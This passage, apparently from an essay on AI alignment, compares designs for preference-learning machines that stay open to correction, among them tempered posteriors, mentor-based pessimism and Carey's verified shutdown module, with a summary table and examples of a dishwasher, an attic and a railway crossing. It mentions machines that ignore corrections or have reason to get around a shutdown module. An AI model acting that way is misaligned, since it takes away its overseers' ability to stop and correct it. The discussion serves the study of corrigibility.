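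A designer could instead keep the machine exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, and let the person decide. But the machine would then be indifferent wherever she could press the button, so it would defer to her on every decision there, which Carey notes defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. He doesn't solve the problem, but he thinks it quite feasible to describe a system within CIRL that meets all three requirements.

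Even a perfect module helps only if the person uses it in time. She loses little if she stops a noisy dishwasher after a minute, but she can't recover the contents of the attic once the machine has thrown them out.

### The designs compared

| Design | Guarantee | What it still needs | Main cost | The midnight dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring β (Bobu and colleagues) | None proved; less false learning in robot tests | Behaviour that looks careless under every wrong θ | False alarms, and corrections the machine may ignore | The machine may ask, if it notices that her reaction doesn't fit |
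| Tempered posterior (Grünwald and van Ommen) | Less overconfidence; good results in regression tests | A good hypothesis in the prior | Slower learning | It runs |
| Pessimism with a mentor (Cohen and Hutter) | Eventually matches the mentor; probably causes no unprecedented event | The true environment and mentor in its classes, and a visible reward | Intractable in general | It probably doesn't run, unless someone has run it at midnight before |
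| Partial hypotheses (Appel and Kosoy) | Average reward at least as high as any true hypothesis guarantees | One useful true hypothesis, and a known or visible reward | No efficient algorithm | It runs, unless the reward counts noise |
| Learning without a prior (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | About 63% of the best joint result in the long run | A visible reward, a person who follows the algorithm, and preferences the machine can't influence | A very large number of rounds | The machine learns to wait, because the reward falls |
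| Verified shutdown module (Carey) | She can stop the machine, if the requirements hold | A machine with no reason to get around the module | No known way to ensure this | She stops it |

A designer could combine several of these, for example by using a low β as the signal to hand over to a mentor, with a shutdown module to back up both. The combination might still fail on the road with the unguarded crossing. If comfort explains the driver's usual trips almost perfectly, β stays high and gives no warning. If she once took that road before she noticed the crossing, the trip has a precedent, and pessimism offers less protection. By the time she sees the train, it may be too late to press the shutdown button.
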